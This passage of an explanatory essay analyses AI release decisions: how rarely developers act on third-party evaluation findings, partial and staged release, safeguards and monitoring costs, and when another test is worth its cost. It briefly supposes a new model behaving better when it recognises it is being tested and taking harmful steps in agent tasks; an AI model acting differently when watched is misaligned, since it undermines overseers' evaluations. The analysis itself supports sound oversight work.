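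A good evaluation reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, also from November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and other outside groups. The researchers identified 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of a wider set of 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

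The 86% is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, because they may have fixed some problems quietly or without crediting the evaluator. Even so, if the developer reports no fix and no new test, the cautious assumption for an outsider assessing a new release is that the old finding still applies.

### Options between release and refusal

A developer can release a model for some uses and not others. The invented assistant could use the new model for chat and keep the old one for agent tasks. This would avoid the worst result in the data and lose only part of the benefit.

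The developer could also add safeguards. If the old model takes a harmful step in 10% of agent tasks, the new one's estimated rate is 19.8%. A safeguard that asked for confirmation before risky actions would have to prevent about half of the new model's harmful steps to match the old model's rate. At the upper end of the interval that allows for overlap, the new model's rate is about 31%, and the safeguard would have to prevent 68% of its harmful steps. The developer would need to measure the safeguard's effect on the new model, because a safeguard that worked on the old one may miss different mistakes.

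Safeguards also take computing power to run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. In the same August post, the company describes pausing one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It put its largest planned run of that kind on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. This kind of delay is useful because the company named work that could change the decision, and without new evidence a pause would only postpone the problem.

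Starting a staged release with a randomly chosen 1% of users cuts both the harm from an unsafe model and the benefit from an acceptable one by about 99%. The loss ratio stays near 100, so a release that fails the decision rule for everyone also fails it for the 1%. A first stage makes sense if the developer picks users who can do less damage, such as testers working with copies of their files, or expects to learn enough to justify the risk. It offers little protection against harms that a single malicious user could cause, unless the developer vets the users.

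### When another test is worth its cost

Another test has value only if it could change the decision. The developer is currently holding the model back from agent use, and there is a 30% probability that the model is acceptable and the delay is needless. A perfect test would prevent that mistake, so no test can be worth more than 30% of the loss from a needless delay.

Real tests are worth less than a perfect one. To reverse the decision, a new agent test would have to lower the odds that the model is unsafe from 2.3:1 to 1:100, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 0.004. The table shows the value of one more independent test, minus the expected loss from wrongly clearing an unsafe model. It assumes that the old model misbehaves in about 10% of trials.

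| Trials per model | Standard error | Chance of clearing the model if it is acceptable | Value, as a share of the cost of a needless delay |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90 | 0.50 | 0.06% | under 0.01% |
| 360 | 0.25 | 28% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 87% | 25% |

A fifth agent test as small as the first four would be almost worthless, because even a very good result would almost never outweigh the existing evidence. A test with eleven times as many trials would provide most of the available value. If a needless delay would cost $10 million, the larger test would be worth paying up to about $2.5 million for, including the cost of waiting for its result.

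These figures assume that the new test is unbiased. If the evaluator's uncertainty about the test's bias is 0.3 on the log odds scale, the value of the 1,000-trial test falls from 25% to under 1%. The developer would do better to spend the money on testing in a more realistic setting.

Tests are most useful when a decision is close, so further testing would help more with the chat decision. If we allow for a bias of 0.2, give or take 0.3, releasing the model for chat and holding it back have almost equal expected losses. Perfect knowledge would then be worth about 98% of the loss from a needless delay. More prompts of the same kind would add little, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether the new model behaves better when it recognises a test. The developer could instead have both models redo a sample of past conversations, as OpenAI did with coding tasks.

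If that comparison confirmed a bias of 0.2 and reduced the uncertainty to 0.1, the odds that the model is unsafe in chat would fall to about 1 to 3,000, and the developer could release it for chat. If the comparison instead showed a bias of 0.6 with the same uncertainty, the odds would be about 1 to 18, and the developer should keep the old model in use.
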